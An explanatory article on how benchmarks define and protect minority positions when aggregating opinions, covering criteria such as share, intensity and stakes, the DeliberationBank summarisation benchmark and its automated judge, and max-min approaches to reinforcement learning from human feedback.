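# Defining a minority position by size, intensity and stakes in aggregation benchmarks

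## What makes a position a minority position, and how a benchmark tests its survival

An aggregation benchmark is a standardised test of a procedure that turns the views of many people into one result. The procedure may be a vote, a written summary of public comments, a debate, or the training of a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) on many people's ratings. To test whether minority views survive the procedure, researchers must first decide which views to track.

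A minority position is an answer to a contested question that a benchmark's designers label as needing protection. Designers often choose it by how few people hold it, but they can also go by how strongly people hold it, how much the outcome changes their lives, or a choice about which people to count. The same vote or summary can pass the test under one criterion and fail it under another.

### The parts of a benchmark

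A benchmark starts from a contested question. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of attempts to make language models reflect human disagreement, uses the example of whether a city should expand car-free streets. The designers then choose a reference population, the set of people whose positions they count. It could be everyone in the city, or only the people who live on the streets concerned. A member of that population who takes a position is its holder. In the survey's invented figures, 50% want to expand the car-free streets broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

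The designers then need a criterion for which of these count as minority positions. A size criterion, such as "fewer than a quarter of residents hold it", picks out the position of the 20% who want no change. A criterion based on how badly the change would affect people might instead pick out the call for exemptions, if the residents who cannot walk far support it.

The procedure under test may be an aggregation rule, which turns many people's positions into one result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines such rules formally for two options. Each person's vote is +1 or −1, and a rule is a function from the full list of votes to a decision. Majority rule adds the votes and takes the sign of the total. A reward model, a program that learns from people's ratings how to score a language model's answers, does a similar job with messier inputs. Deliberation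 is an exchange of reasons among people or agents before or instead of a vote. When the agents are language models, a position may survive because of the underlying model and not because of anyone's reasons. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found in its experiments that the majority stance after discussion often matched what the underlying model answered on its own.

The last part is the survival measure, the number a benchmark reports for how well a labelled position fares in the result. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) has all of these parts: questions on topics such as tariff policy, participants' opinions, two ways of labelling minority opinions, language-model summaries of 1,000 opinions each, and a score for how well each summary represents an individual opinion.

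### Share, intensity, stakes and the population counted

An apartment building with twenty households is enough to illustrate the four criteria.

- **Population share** is the fraction of the counted population that holds a position: if three of the twenty households want to ban dogs, the ban has a share of 15%.
- **Intensity** is how strongly a holder prefers their position to the alternative, by their own report or choices: one tenant shrugs at the new colour of the stairwell, and another gives up a weekend to collect signatures against it.
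- **Stakes** are how much the outcome changes a holder's life or interests, whether or not they feel strongly about it: switching off the lift at night barely touches a tenant on the ground floor and confines a wheelchair user on the fifth.
- **Reference population** settles what the share is a share of: the three households that want to ban dogs may be three of the four on the top floor and still only three of the twenty in the building.

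The top floor in the last example has a local majority, which is a position held by most people in one part of the reference population but only a minority of the whole. Courts encounter the same pattern in places such as Quebec.

These criteria can easily give different results. Two households that would have preferred green paint make up 10% of the building, so a share criterion labels theirs a minority position, even though they may have forgotten the matter in a month. Conversely, suppose a rent rise falls on fourteen households and pays for a garage that the other six use. The fourteen are a majority, yet a criterion based on stakes could label their position as the one that needs protection. Intensity and stakes can also differ. The wheelchair user may not have read the notice about the lift, while the tenant with the petition has little at stake beyond the paint colour. Democratic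 theorists use the term "intensity problem" for the clash between a majority that hardly cares and a minority that cares a great deal.

In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to what they have at stake in it. They define stakes by people's interests, in the broad sense of human flourishing, so feeling strongly about a decision is not enough to earn extra power over it. They worry about a majority with little at stake imposing a great loss on a minority. In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby object to weighting votes this way and argue that personal autonomy supports a different criterion.

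Even share, which looks like the simplest criterion, requires a designer to set a threshold, which can work as a floor. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how people judge AI answers on political topics, draws on a theory under which, in a population of *n* people with room for *k* sides, every group of at least *n*/*k* people with sufficiently similar views is guaranteed representation. With 1,000 people and four sides, the floor is 250, so a group of 200 has no guarantee. The guarantee depends on how many people hold a position, however plausible its arguments. A designer also has to decide where one position ends and the next begins. If 50% of people want more car-free streets, but 26% mean the centre and 24% mean the whole city, counting them separately with a threshold of a quarter produces a new minority position although nobody has changed their mind.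 Wu and Bodhwani similarly point out that if a system gives every perspective equal weight, splitting one perspective in two increases its influence.

### A minority position is not a minority group

Members of a minority group share a characteristic, such as religion or ethnicity, that most of the population lacks. Group membership is a poor stand-in for opinion, as data from about 200 students at the University of Notre Dame, a Catholic university in the United States, show. In *Topology or Demography?*, Stępień, Janik and colleagues (2026) used the data to study where errors occur in a model of opinion dynamics, which predicts how people's opinions change as they interact. They counted students as a religious minority if at least one parent was not Roman Catholic, which was true of 40% of the sample. On euthanasia, 39.3% of these students held the less popular view, compared with 20.7%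 of the students with two Catholic parents.

Students in the religious minority were nearly twice as likely as the others to hold the minority position, but about 61% of them still held the popular one. In a benchmark with 200 students, roughly 80 would belong to the religious minority, and about 31 of those would hold the minority position, as would about 25 of the other 120. If the designer protected the religious minority in order to protect the minority position, the protected group would include about 49 students who held the popular position and leave out about 25 of the 56 who held the minority one.

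The same holds for other groups in the data. On federal spending on social security, 17.2% of the students who were not white held the less popular view, compared with 5.1% of white students, so more than four in five of the ethnic minority held the popular view. Stępień and colleagues also tracked students who had changed a default Facebook privacy setting, a group with no obvious politics, and 35.5% of them held the less popular view on euthanasia. That is close to the figure for the religious minority, which is a reason to be wary of treating a group's higher rate as the group's opinion. Who counts as a religious minority also depends on the reference population. Students with two Catholic parents are the majority in this sample but would be a minority in the United States.

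*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier work on opinion summaries that tried to prevent the exclusion of social groups, and other work that looks at the coverage of opinions. A summary could achieve the first aim but not the second. For example, if it quoted students from both religious backgrounds equally often, it could still leave out the less popular view on euthanasia, because most students of either background did not hold it.

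### Ways to measure survival

Suppose a city council publishes a summary of opinion on car-free streets and then decides. How do the 20% who want to keep current access fare?

The most demanding measure is whether the position wins. A minority victory, in which the side with fewer people wins, cannot happen in a majority vote between two options, so a benchmark that labels positions by their share of the voters will always record zero minority victories in such votes. The measure becomes informative under deliberation, because participants can change their minds. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) examines groups of language-model agents in which fewer than half begin with the correct answer, and investigates when discussion still leads the group to that answer. A minority victory is desirable there because the minority is right. Questions like the one about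 car-free streets have no answer key, so frequent minority victories on them could equally mean that the procedure ignores most people.

A much less demanding test is whether the text mentions the position. Wu and Bodhwani define coverage as the fraction of the views with human support that appear in a system's output, so a summary that contains two of the three views on car-free streets has a coverage of two thirds. Since a system could raise its coverage by listing every view it can generate, they pair coverage with validity, the fraction of the listed views that people support. Someone who holds a position may still want much more than a mention. OP-Bench, a benchmark of 60 questions with users' own written opinions, originally instructed an automated judge to estimate whether a user would feel that the whole response represents their view. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for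 Large Language Models* (2026) changed the instructions so that the judge rewards a response for including the user's view among others. A response with a single clause about access for cars could score well under the changed instructions and badly under the original ones.

Designers can also require that a position keep weight in proportion to its share, so that a view held by 20% of the population gets about 20% of the emphasis. *WARP* (2026), which concerns automated answers about what a community thinks, tries out judging instructions that include the true shares and under which an answer counts as misleading if it gives a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) applies a proportional standard to the draft statements an AI mediator offers a group, which together should mirror the spread of opinion in the group. The paper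 concedes that this is hard to measure, because common ground often involves syntheses that go beyond the initial opinions.

A system can also get a good proportional score while leaving out a minority position entirely. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a system that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. Total variation distance, a common measure of error, is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½(0 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. A prediction of 60%, 30% and 10% has the same error but keeps all three answers.

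Finally, designers can find out whether people who hold the minority position accept the result. Residents who wanted to keep current access may lose the decision and still accept it, for instance if the council grants exemptions and gives its reasons. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* makes approval its standard for AI answers and looks for the highest level of approval that the sides give equally. This gives the smaller side more representation per head than the larger one, which the paper defends partly by arguing that minority groups often have less social power. This approach is hard to reconcile with the instructions in *WARP*, because a text that gives a 10% view as much room as a 70% view is misleading by the proportional standard but may be the one both sides approve of equally. Wu and Bodhwani answer that protecting minorities, recovering population frequencies and helping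 the worst-served group can each justify different weights, so researchers have to say which goal they are pursuing.

### Why intensity and stakes need a common scale

Counting the people who hold a position requires only that each person say which option they prefer. Majority rule adds up the answers without comparing how strongly people feel. Weighing one person's intensity or stakes against another's requires an interpersonal comparison, which treats the two as measurable on the same scale.

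Four neighbours rate a proposal and its alternative from 0 to 10. Three rate the proposal 2 points higher than the alternative, and the fourth rates it 7 points lower. The proposal passes by headcount, three to one, but fails on total points, 6 against 7. If the fourth neighbour habitually uses large numbers, the same loss might be 3.5 points on the others' scale. The proposal would then win on points too, 6 against 3.5, with no change in the headcount or in anyone's feelings.

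Adding up people's welfare requires what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a unit comparison, which means that the ratio of one person's gain to another's loss must be meaningful. If *W*ᵢ is the welfare of person *i*, replacing it with *aW*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ doesn't change which option has the larger total, provided that the positive number *a* is the same for everybody. The starting points *b*ᵢ can differ because they cancel out when one option's total is subtracted from the other's. A benchmark that protects whoever ends up worst off instead requires a level comparison, a judgement that one person is worse off than another.

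Scholars have long disputed whether such comparisons make sense. Kenneth Arrow, the economist who did most to found modern social choice theory, wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen argued that a planner who ranks outcomes by how good they are for society may need such comparisons, even if a voting method can work without them. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) reviews the claim that social choice requires interpersonal comparisons of welfare, and concludes that it is false on a narrow reading but fits the current state of the field on a broader one. Sen's distinction seems the useful one for benchmarks. A count is enough to report which side won, but judging a result unfair because the losers lost more than the winners gained is a social evaluation, which requires the common scale.

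With that scale, a designer can weight votes by stakes instead of only counting heads. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe a 40% minority with high stakes that would lose a simple majority vote to a 60% majority with low stakes. If votes are weighted in proportion to stakes, the minority wins when its members have, on average, more than 1.5 times as much at stake as members of the majority, since 40 × 1.5 = 60. They also present a theorem that if each person's vote is weighted by the size of their gain or loss between two options, and everyone votes in their own interest, the weighted majority always favours the option with the greater total benefit. The theorem also covers totals in which gains to the badly off count for more. They consider equal votes acceptable where stakes are roughly equal, as they believe is the case in general elections.

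Someone still has to set the weights. One method creates a common scale by stipulating that everyone's best outcome counts as 1 and their worst as 0. One objection is that this treats a person content with cheap food and a person satisfied only by caviar as equally well off when each gets what they want. Measures based on resources, or on what people are able to do, avoid that problem, which makes stakes somewhat easier to compare than feelings. But these measures require a judgement about which interests matter and how much. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept this requirement and tie the measurement of stakes to a theory of justice. They warn that weights set without one would sometimes work against justice.

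## DeliberationBank: two definitions of minority that pick out different people

DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing how well language models summarise public opinion, labels minorities in two ways. One label marks people who said they disagreed with most of the country, and the other marks people whose written opinions were computed to be the most unusual. The dataset does not record people's feelings or interests, so it needs no common scale for them. The two labels picked out largely different people, but *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* reports that summaries represented both groups less well than everyone else.

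### From 3,000 opinions to a score

DeliberationBank includes 3,000 written opinions on ten questions. Five of the questions have two opposing answers, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five are open-ended, such as how people would change the tipping system. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion, and nobody answered more than one question.

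Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions, and 4,500 new participants judged them, six per summary. Each participant first wrote their own opinion, then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their perspective, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. They also compared it with another summary on the same four points.

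The researchers used 80% of these judgments to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that reads a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how that person would score the summary. They needed an automatic judge because the main test required nearly 700,000 scores. In that test, 18 language models summarised subsets of 10 to 300 opinions, three times per subset, and the judge scored every summary against every opinion that went into it. DeliberationJudge takes about 0.03 seconds per score, while most of the general-purpose models the researchers tried as judges took more than 8 seconds.

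The researchers scaled the comparisons to run from −1 to 7, left the ratings at 1 to 5, and then converted the full −1 to 7 range to scores from 0 to 1. A rating of 1 therefore becomes (1 + 1)/8 = 0.25, a rating of 5 becomes 0.75, and one rating point is worth 0.125. This conversion makes the gaps between minority and non-minority opinions easier to read.

The 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored close together. Their averages over the four qualities ranged from 0.550 (Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model) to 0.622 (GPT-5 Mini). The models were told to write an overall summary of the comments but were not told to include rare views, so a low score for a rare view may partly reflect the instructions.

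### Asking the respondent

To test how minorities fared, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions. The first was whether the Trump administration's tariff policy would help or harm the US economy and society, and the second was how AI had changed the respondent's life.

Respondents also said whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most people in the US, answering yes, no or "I'm not sure". The researchers counted only those who answered yes as a minority and put everyone else, including the unsure, in the comparison group. They then calculated the gap by subtracting the minority's average representativeness score from the comparison group's.

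The label depends on what respondents believe about the rest of the country, which they can get wrong. *Position* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026), which argues for using AI to support public deliberation, cites research in which partisans systematically overestimated how extreme their opponents' views were. Someone who makes that mistake could hold a common view and still answer yes. A person with a very rare view who has no idea what others think will probably answer "I'm not sure" and end up in the comparison group. If summaries also represent such people badly, including them lowers the comparison group's average and makes the gap look smaller than it is.

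The question about AI raises another difficulty, because there may be no single account of how AI has changed people's lives that most Americans would give. A respondent who uses a chatbot to plan meals could truthfully say that most people would answer differently, and so could nearly everyone else. This is less of a problem for the tariff question, which has two sides, so most people can be on one of them.

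### Finding the unusual texts

The other method requires no extra question. The researchers used a language model to turn each opinion into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They grouped the opinions by stance for the tariff question and by topic for the question about AI. Within each group, they ranked the opinions by local outlier factor and labelled the top tenth as minority opinions.

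Local outlier factor (LOF) compares how crowded the area around one point is with how crowded it is around that point's nearest neighbours. Let *d*(*o*, *p*) be the distance between opinions *o* and *p*, and choose a number of neighbours *k*. Let *r*(*p*) be the distance from *p* to its own *k*-th nearest neighbour. The standard calculation has three steps:

1. Measure the distance from *o* to each of its *k* nearest neighbours, but never count it as less than *r*(*p*): reach(*o*, *p*) = max{*d*(*o*, *p*), *r*(*p*)}. This keeps tiny differences between near-identical texts from distorting the result.
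2. Take the average of these distances and invert it, which gives the local density: density(*o*) = 1 / average reach(*o*, *p*).
3. Divide the neighbours' average density by the density of *o*: LOF(*o*) = average density(*p*) / density(*o*).

An LOF near 1 means that an opinion lies in an area about as crowded as its neighbours', and a much higher LOF means that it is isolated. Suppose four opinions lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 6, and *k* is 2. The opinion at 6 has its nearest neighbours at 2 and 1, at distances of 4 and 5, which average 4.5. Its density is therefore 1/4.5, or about 0.22. Its neighbours' densities are 0.67 and 0.5, which average 0.58. The LOF of the opinion at 6 is 0.58/0.22, or about 2.6, while the other three opinions get between 0.9 and 1.3.

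This procedure fixes the size of the minority in advance. If a thousand people all gave nearly the same answer, it would still label a hundred of them as the minority. It also detects isolated texts better than small groups. If thirty people made almost the same rare argument and *k* were twenty, each of them would have twenty close neighbours, and the procedure would probably label none of them. But an off-topic or hard-to-understand opinion could easily count as an outlier.

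### The question with the larger gap changes

Both methods produced a gap on both questions:

| Question | Gap for self-reported minorities | Gap for outliers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tariffs | up to 0.08 | 0.03 |
| AI in daily life | about 0.02 | 0.04 |

Minorities fared worse on tariffs when identified by self-report, but worse on the question about AI when identified by the outlier method. A researcher deciding which topic needs a better summariser would get opposite answers from the two columns.

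We can't tell from the table how much the definition changed the result on tariffs, because the self-reported figure of 0.08 is the largest gap for any model, while the outlier figure of 0.03 is an average over models. The first would have looked larger even if the two definitions had given identical averages. On the five-point rating scale, 0.08 is about two thirds of a point, 0.04 is about a third, and 0.02 is about a sixth. These differences aren't huge, but 0.08 is more than the difference between the best and worst overall scores among the 18 models.

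*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* argues that the self-reported gap is larger on tariffs than on AI because fewer people called themselves a minority on tariffs, which makes a model more likely to overlook them. The outlier results fit this explanation to some extent, since outliers make up a tenth of the opinions on both questions and their gap is not larger on tariffs.

Another possibility is that people who called themselves a minority on tariffs were often on the less popular side. A summary that played down that side would then represent many of them badly. The outlier method would not detect this, because it is applied separately to those who expect a positive impact and those who expect a negative one. Counting how many self-reported minorities took each side would help test this explanation.

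As a control, the researchers also drew as many opinions at random as there were outliers and compared their scores with those of other opinions. The gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap for outliers.

The outlier method works on any collection of texts, so the researchers also applied it to the 300 original opinions on each of the ten questions. The average gap for minorities was 0.0364, compared with 0.0011 for random groups, and the paper describes the minority gap as 34.4 times as large. The size of the gap, about 0.3 rating points, is more informative than this ratio. The expected gap between two random groups is zero, so with enough opinions the ratio could grow to almost any size without minorities faring any worse.

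A random group controls for size but not for unusualness, which can itself lower the representativeness score. The outlier method labels an opinion because its meaning is far from that of its neighbours, and the score measures how well a summary captures the opinion's meaning. A short summary of what a thousand people wrote will usually be closer to the typical opinions than to the isolated ones. Some gap is therefore almost guaranteed, and the useful information is how large it is and whether it is smaller for some models. Across the models, the average gap on the ten questions ranged only from 0.0310 to 0.0404. The paper takes this as a sign that the bias is universal, but it could also mean that much of the gap comes from the opinions or the judge, which were the same for every model.

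### How many people are in both groups

The researchers compared the two groups using the Jaccard index, which is the number of people in both groups divided by the number in at least one. It was 0.090 on tariffs and 0.096 on AI, so fewer than one in ten of the people labelled by either method were labelled by both.

Some overlap would occur by chance, so it helps to know the actual numbers. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* gives an "intersection rate" of 0.018 for tariffs but doesn't define the term. The rate is smaller than the Jaccard index, so its denominator must be larger than the number of people in at least one group. The obvious candidate is all 1,000 opinions. What follows is an inference from that reading:

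- 18 people are in both groups, since 0.018 × 1,000 = 18.
- 200 people are in at least one group, since 18/200 = 0.090.
- About 100 people are outliers, because the method labels a tenth of each stance group.
- About 118 people called themselves a minority, since 118 + 100 − 18 = 200.

If being an outlier were unrelated to calling oneself a minority, about a tenth of the 118, or roughly 12 people, would be outliers. The split of the 118 between the two sides doesn't affect this figure, because the method takes a tenth of each side. The observed 18 is about two standard deviations above 12, which suggests a weak connection between the two labels but isn't strong evidence of one. The observed Jaccard index of 0.090 is much closer to the 0.057 expected by chance than to the maximum of about 0.85 for groups of these sizes.

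The Jaccard index is slightly higher on the question about AI, at 0.096, but the overlap may be even closer to chance, because more people called themselves a minority on that question and larger groups overlap more by accident. If 300 people had done so, for instance, this index would mean about 35 people were in both groups, compared with 30 expected by chance.

The paper explains the difference by treating the groups as two types of minority perspective, which is reasonable given how the labels work. A woman might expect tariffs to help the economy, give the usual reason and believe that most Americans disagree with her. She would be a minority by self-report but not by the outlier method. A man might expect tariffs to do harm and believe that most people agree, but base his view on an obscure episode in shipping history. He could easily be an outlier without feeling like a minority.

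People who retell the result tend to drop the distinction. The project page for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* presents only the self-reports and calls them a "ground-truth partition" of the opinions. Enríquez and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the benchmark, cite it as showing that summaries systematically underrepresent minority perspectives, but don't mention that "minority" refers to two groups with few members in common. A developer who read only that citation and improved how a summariser treats unusual arguments might not help about 100 of the 118 people who said that most of the country disagreed with them on tariffs.

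### Neither label counts who holds a position

Neither method directly identifies the positions that few people hold. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 respondents expect tariffs to do harm and 200 expect them to do good. The outlier method labels 80 people on the larger side and 20 on the smaller side as minority. The other 180 people who expect tariffs to do good count as non-minority, although their side makes up only a fifth of the sample. This is because the method marks rare reasoning, and it labels a tenth of each side however the sample splits.

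Self-reports are closer to a count of positions, but they record people's guesses about how many others share their view. If everyone had known national opinion and thought only about which side they were on, everyone on the less popular side would have answered yes and everyone else no. In a sample that reflected the country, the share answering yes would then have matched that side's share of the population. By the calculation above, about 12% answered yes. Unless the country was split roughly 88 to 12 on tariffs, many people must have misjudged the majority, been unsure about it or had something more specific in mind than their side.

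For the tariff question, the researchers had already sorted the opinions by stance, so they could have used population share to label the less common stance as the minority position, then compared the average scores of the two sides. For an open-ended question, they would first have had to sort the answers into positions. Research on the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements for groups to agree on, defined minorities by the side people took on an agreement scale.

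The two methods also use different reference populations. Respondents compared themselves with most people in the US, while the outlier method compares each opinion only with others in the same stance or topic group. An argument that is rare among the 1,000 respondents may be common in the country, and analyzing their texts alone would not reveal this.

Neither method measures intensity or stakes. An importer who expects tariffs to close her business and a student who has never thought about tariffs receive the same label if they write similar texts and answer the follow-up question the same way. The importer might mention her business in her opinion, and a good summary might include it, but neither method would give her priority. Nor would either give priority to someone who answers the question about AI by saying they lost their job to it. If many others write something similar, the outlier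 method will treat that answer as ordinary, however much the person has lost.

### How far to trust the judge

All of these gaps depend on DeliberationJudge, because the people who wrote the 1,000 opinions didn't rate the summaries. The researchers compared the judge's scores with human judgments kept out of its training. Averaged over the four qualities, the correlation was about 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking and 0 is none. The best general-purpose model they compared, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored about 0.20. For representativeness alone, the judge's correlation was 0.47. By a related measure it was 0.504, so the judge's scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in people's scores.

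Some of the disagreement may come from the human ratings, since only one person provided each judgment and people differ in how generously they rate. The judge's random errors are also less of a problem for this test, because scores that are too high and too low largely cancel out in an average over a hundred people.

Errors that go in the same direction for a whole group don't cancel out. If DeliberationJudge gives low scores to unusually worded opinions even when the summary covers them, outliers will appear worse represented than the people who wrote them would say they are. This is a realistic concern because the judge had fewer unusual opinions than ordinary ones to learn from. It also learned from summaries of at most 300 opinions and then had to score summaries of 1,000.

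The judge is much weaker on unfamiliar topics. Its correlation for representativeness fell to 0.20 on two new questions, about mobile phones in schools and flexible work. Tariffs and AI in daily life were among the ten topics it had trained on, so this drop doesn't directly affect the main results. But it would affect a city council that used the judge on a local planning dispute without collecting new human ratings first.

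The researchers could check the gaps fairly simply by showing the summaries to the people who wrote the opinions, including the roughly 118 who called themselves a minority on tariffs and the 100 or so outliers, and asking them how well the summary reflects their view. If both groups gave lower ratings than everyone else, the gaps would no longer depend on the judge. If only the self-reported minority did, the gap for outliers would look like a product of how the judge reads unusual texts.

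## Training a model on majority and minority feedback: a minority defined by population share

DeliberationBank contains no count of how many people held each position. Researchers who study how feedback shapes language models usually start with such a count. They divide raters into groups with different tastes, call the smaller group the minority, and check how well the trained model serves it. But the best-known method for protecting such a minority does not use group size.

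### How a reward model averages its raters

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to tune a language model on people's preferences. They first train the model on examples of good answers. Then they show raters pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

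The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the rewards *r* of two answers into the probability that a rater prefers the first:

*P*(A over B) = exp *r*(A) / (exp *r*(A) + exp *r*(B))

Raters who disagree with each other all feed the same reward model. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out what it learns from them. If group *u* prefers A with probability *p*ᵤ and supplies a share *η*ᵤ of the feedback, the best-fitting reward model predicts the weighted sum:

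*p* = Σ *η*ᵤ*p*ᵤ

Suppose 20% of the feedback comes from people who choose the shorter of two answers 90% of the time, and 80% comes from people who choose it 20% of the time. The learned preference for the shorter answer is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, which is 56 percentage points from the minority's rate and 14 from the majority's. Since 0.34 is below one half, the longer answer gets the higher reward, and the language model learns to write long answers.

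Each group's weight is its share of the feedback, so the reference population is the raters. A group that makes up 40% of a chatbot's users but supplies 10% of the comparisons has a weight of 10%.

### A bound that depends on distance as well as size

The minority's gap of 56 points is the distance between the two groups, 70 points, multiplied by 1 minus the minority's share. Chakraborty and colleagues extend this to any number of groups. They prove a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of the shared reward model, *φ*\*, and the parameters that would fit group *u*:

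‖*φ*\* − *φ*ᵤ‖ ≥ *ε*(1 − *η*ᵤ) / 4*D*

*D* is a limit on the size of the numbers that describe an answer. *ε* measures how distinctive group *u*'s preferences are, as the amount by which *u* lies further from some comparison group than any other group does.

Size matters less in this formula than one might expect. If a group grows from 10% to 40% of the feedback, the factor (1 − *η*ᵤ) falls only from 0.9 to 0.6. If the group's distinctiveness also rose from 0.4 to 0.6, its bound would stay the same, since 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.6 × 0.6.

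A second theorem extends the bound to the reward a group loses when developers train one model for everybody. The published formula again contains *ε*(1 − *η*ᵤ), but the proof squares the distance between the parameters, so the factor should be squared too. It would then fall from 0.81 to 0.36, which would make group size matter more. Both results are lower bounds on the harm, so a group can fare much worse.

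In the proof, distance also determines which group is the minority. Of the two groups whose preferences are furthest apart, the minority is the one further from the remaining groups. If 60% of raters want short answers, 20% want long answers with sources, and 20% want long answers with worked examples, the 60% would be the minority, because the other two groups resemble each other. With only two groups, each is equally far from the other, and the experiments in *MaxMin-RLHF* use population share to decide.

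### A rule that protects the group with the lowest reward

To avoid the averaging, Chakraborty and colleagues give each group its own reward model and train the language model to make the lowest group's reward as high as possible. They take the idea from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by its worst-off member. In symbols, they look for the model *π* that maximises

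minᵤ *F*ᵤ(*π*) − penalty,

where *F*ᵤ(*π*) is the average reward that group *u*'s reward model gives to the answers of *π*. The procedure has three steps:

1. Sort the raters into a fixed number of groups. Each rater goes to the reward model that best predicts their choices, each reward model is refitted to its new members, and the process repeats until the groups settle.
2. Calculate every group's average reward under the current language model and find the lowest.
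3. Adjust the language model to raise that group's reward, then return to step 2.

This objective does not depend on a group's share of the raters. A group that grows from 10% to 40% of the raters gets no more or less protection as a result, and a group of 95% receives all the protection whenever its reward is the lowest.

The rule requires comparing reward levels between groups, which people's choices cannot determine. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same number to every reward in one group's model leaves its predictions unchanged. Suppose group A's average reward is 2 and group B's is 1, so the rule protects B. Adding 3 to all of B's rewards raises its average to 4, and the rule then protects A, although nobody has made a different choice. Designers therefore have to set a common zero point by some other means. The spread of a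 group's rewards is also a poor measure of intensity because it reflects how consistently people choose. Modelling preference strength requires other data.

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) distinguishes a "reward minority", the group with the lowest reward, from a "statistical minority", the group with the fewest people. In one test, on chatbot dialogues, the larger group had the lower reward. The simulated majority gave harmlessness a weight of 70% and helpfulness 30%, while the minority cared only about helpfulness. The majority's average score was negative in every run and the minority's was positive, so a max-min rule would favor the majority. The negative score is weak evidence that the majority was worse off, however, because the helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from two separately trained reward models, and a zero on one may not mean the same as a zero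 on the other.

### Tests with GPT-2 and Tulu2-7B

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested their method on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, which they trained to continue film reviews. They simulated a majority that supplied 80% of the comparisons and preferred positive reviews, and a minority that supplied 20% and preferred short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 wrote positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With the max-min rule, the reviews were both positive and short. Because a review can satisfy both groups, the test shows that averaging can neglect a preference that would have been easy to satisfy. It provides less evidence about groups that want opposite things.

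The larger test used Tulu2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 simulated the raters. In one pair of groups, the majority wanted answers that a primary school pupil could understand, and the minority wanted answers that only a doctoral student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the ratio of the groups from 1:1 to 10:1. They measured how often the single reward model correctly predicted each group's choices. They also measured how often GPT-4, judging by each group's preference, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

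| Training | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Win rate for majority | Win rate for minority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| Single reward, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Max-min | n/a | n/a | 57.5% | 60.0% |

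Most of the drop in the minority's accuracy occurs as the ratio of majority to minority raters goes from 1:1 to 2:1. A group with a third of the raters already has an accuracy below 50%, which is worse than guessing, and shrinking it to an eleventh lowers its accuracy by only another 7 points. Averaging can explain this, because the learned preference moves gradually as the shares change, but accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, and the higher-reward answer switches once the average crosses one half.

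Weighting a benchmark's accuracy by group size can hide harm to the minority. Chakraborty and colleagues report a total accuracy of 56.8% at 10:1, which is the plain average of the two groups' accuracies. Weighting the groups by their shares would give (10 × 71.6 + 42.0)/11 = 68.9%, slightly better than the 68.6% at 1:1.

The max-min rule also did better for the minority in two other pairs of groups, concise against informative answers and friendly against unfriendly ones. At 10:1, the single-reward models had minority win rates of 46.0% and 45.0%, compared with 56.0% and 55.6% under max-min. However, each pair has only one max-min model, and its training data, as described, splits the raters evenly between the groups. The fair comparison is therefore with the single-reward model trained at 1:1. Compared with that model, max-min's advantage for the smaller or less favoured group is about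 8 points on the first pair, 2 on the second and 3 on the third. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so if each prompt counts once, a win rate has a standard error of about 7 points.

### When few people supply the minority's feedback

A test with evenly split feedback provides little evidence about whether the max-min rule can protect a small group. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the film-review test with different shares and found that the minority had to supply roughly 20% of the feedback before it came close to parity with the majority. The original GPT-2 test used that same share.

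The max-min rule does not weight groups by population share, but share still affects how accurately each group's preferences are learned. Each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons, and the bound on its error shrinks with the square root of their number. With 10,000 comparisons in total, a 1% minority supplies 100, so its error bound is about ten times as large as it would be with all 10,000. The rule may therefore correctly identify the group that needs help but rely on a poor estimate of what that group wants.

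SharedRep-RLHF keeps the max-min objective but learns part of the reward model from all groups' comparisons. It assumes that all groups care about the same traits, such as correctness or brevity, but weight them differently. The model learns to recognise these traits from the whole dataset, so it has much less to learn from the minority's own comparisons, which it needs only to estimate that group's weights.

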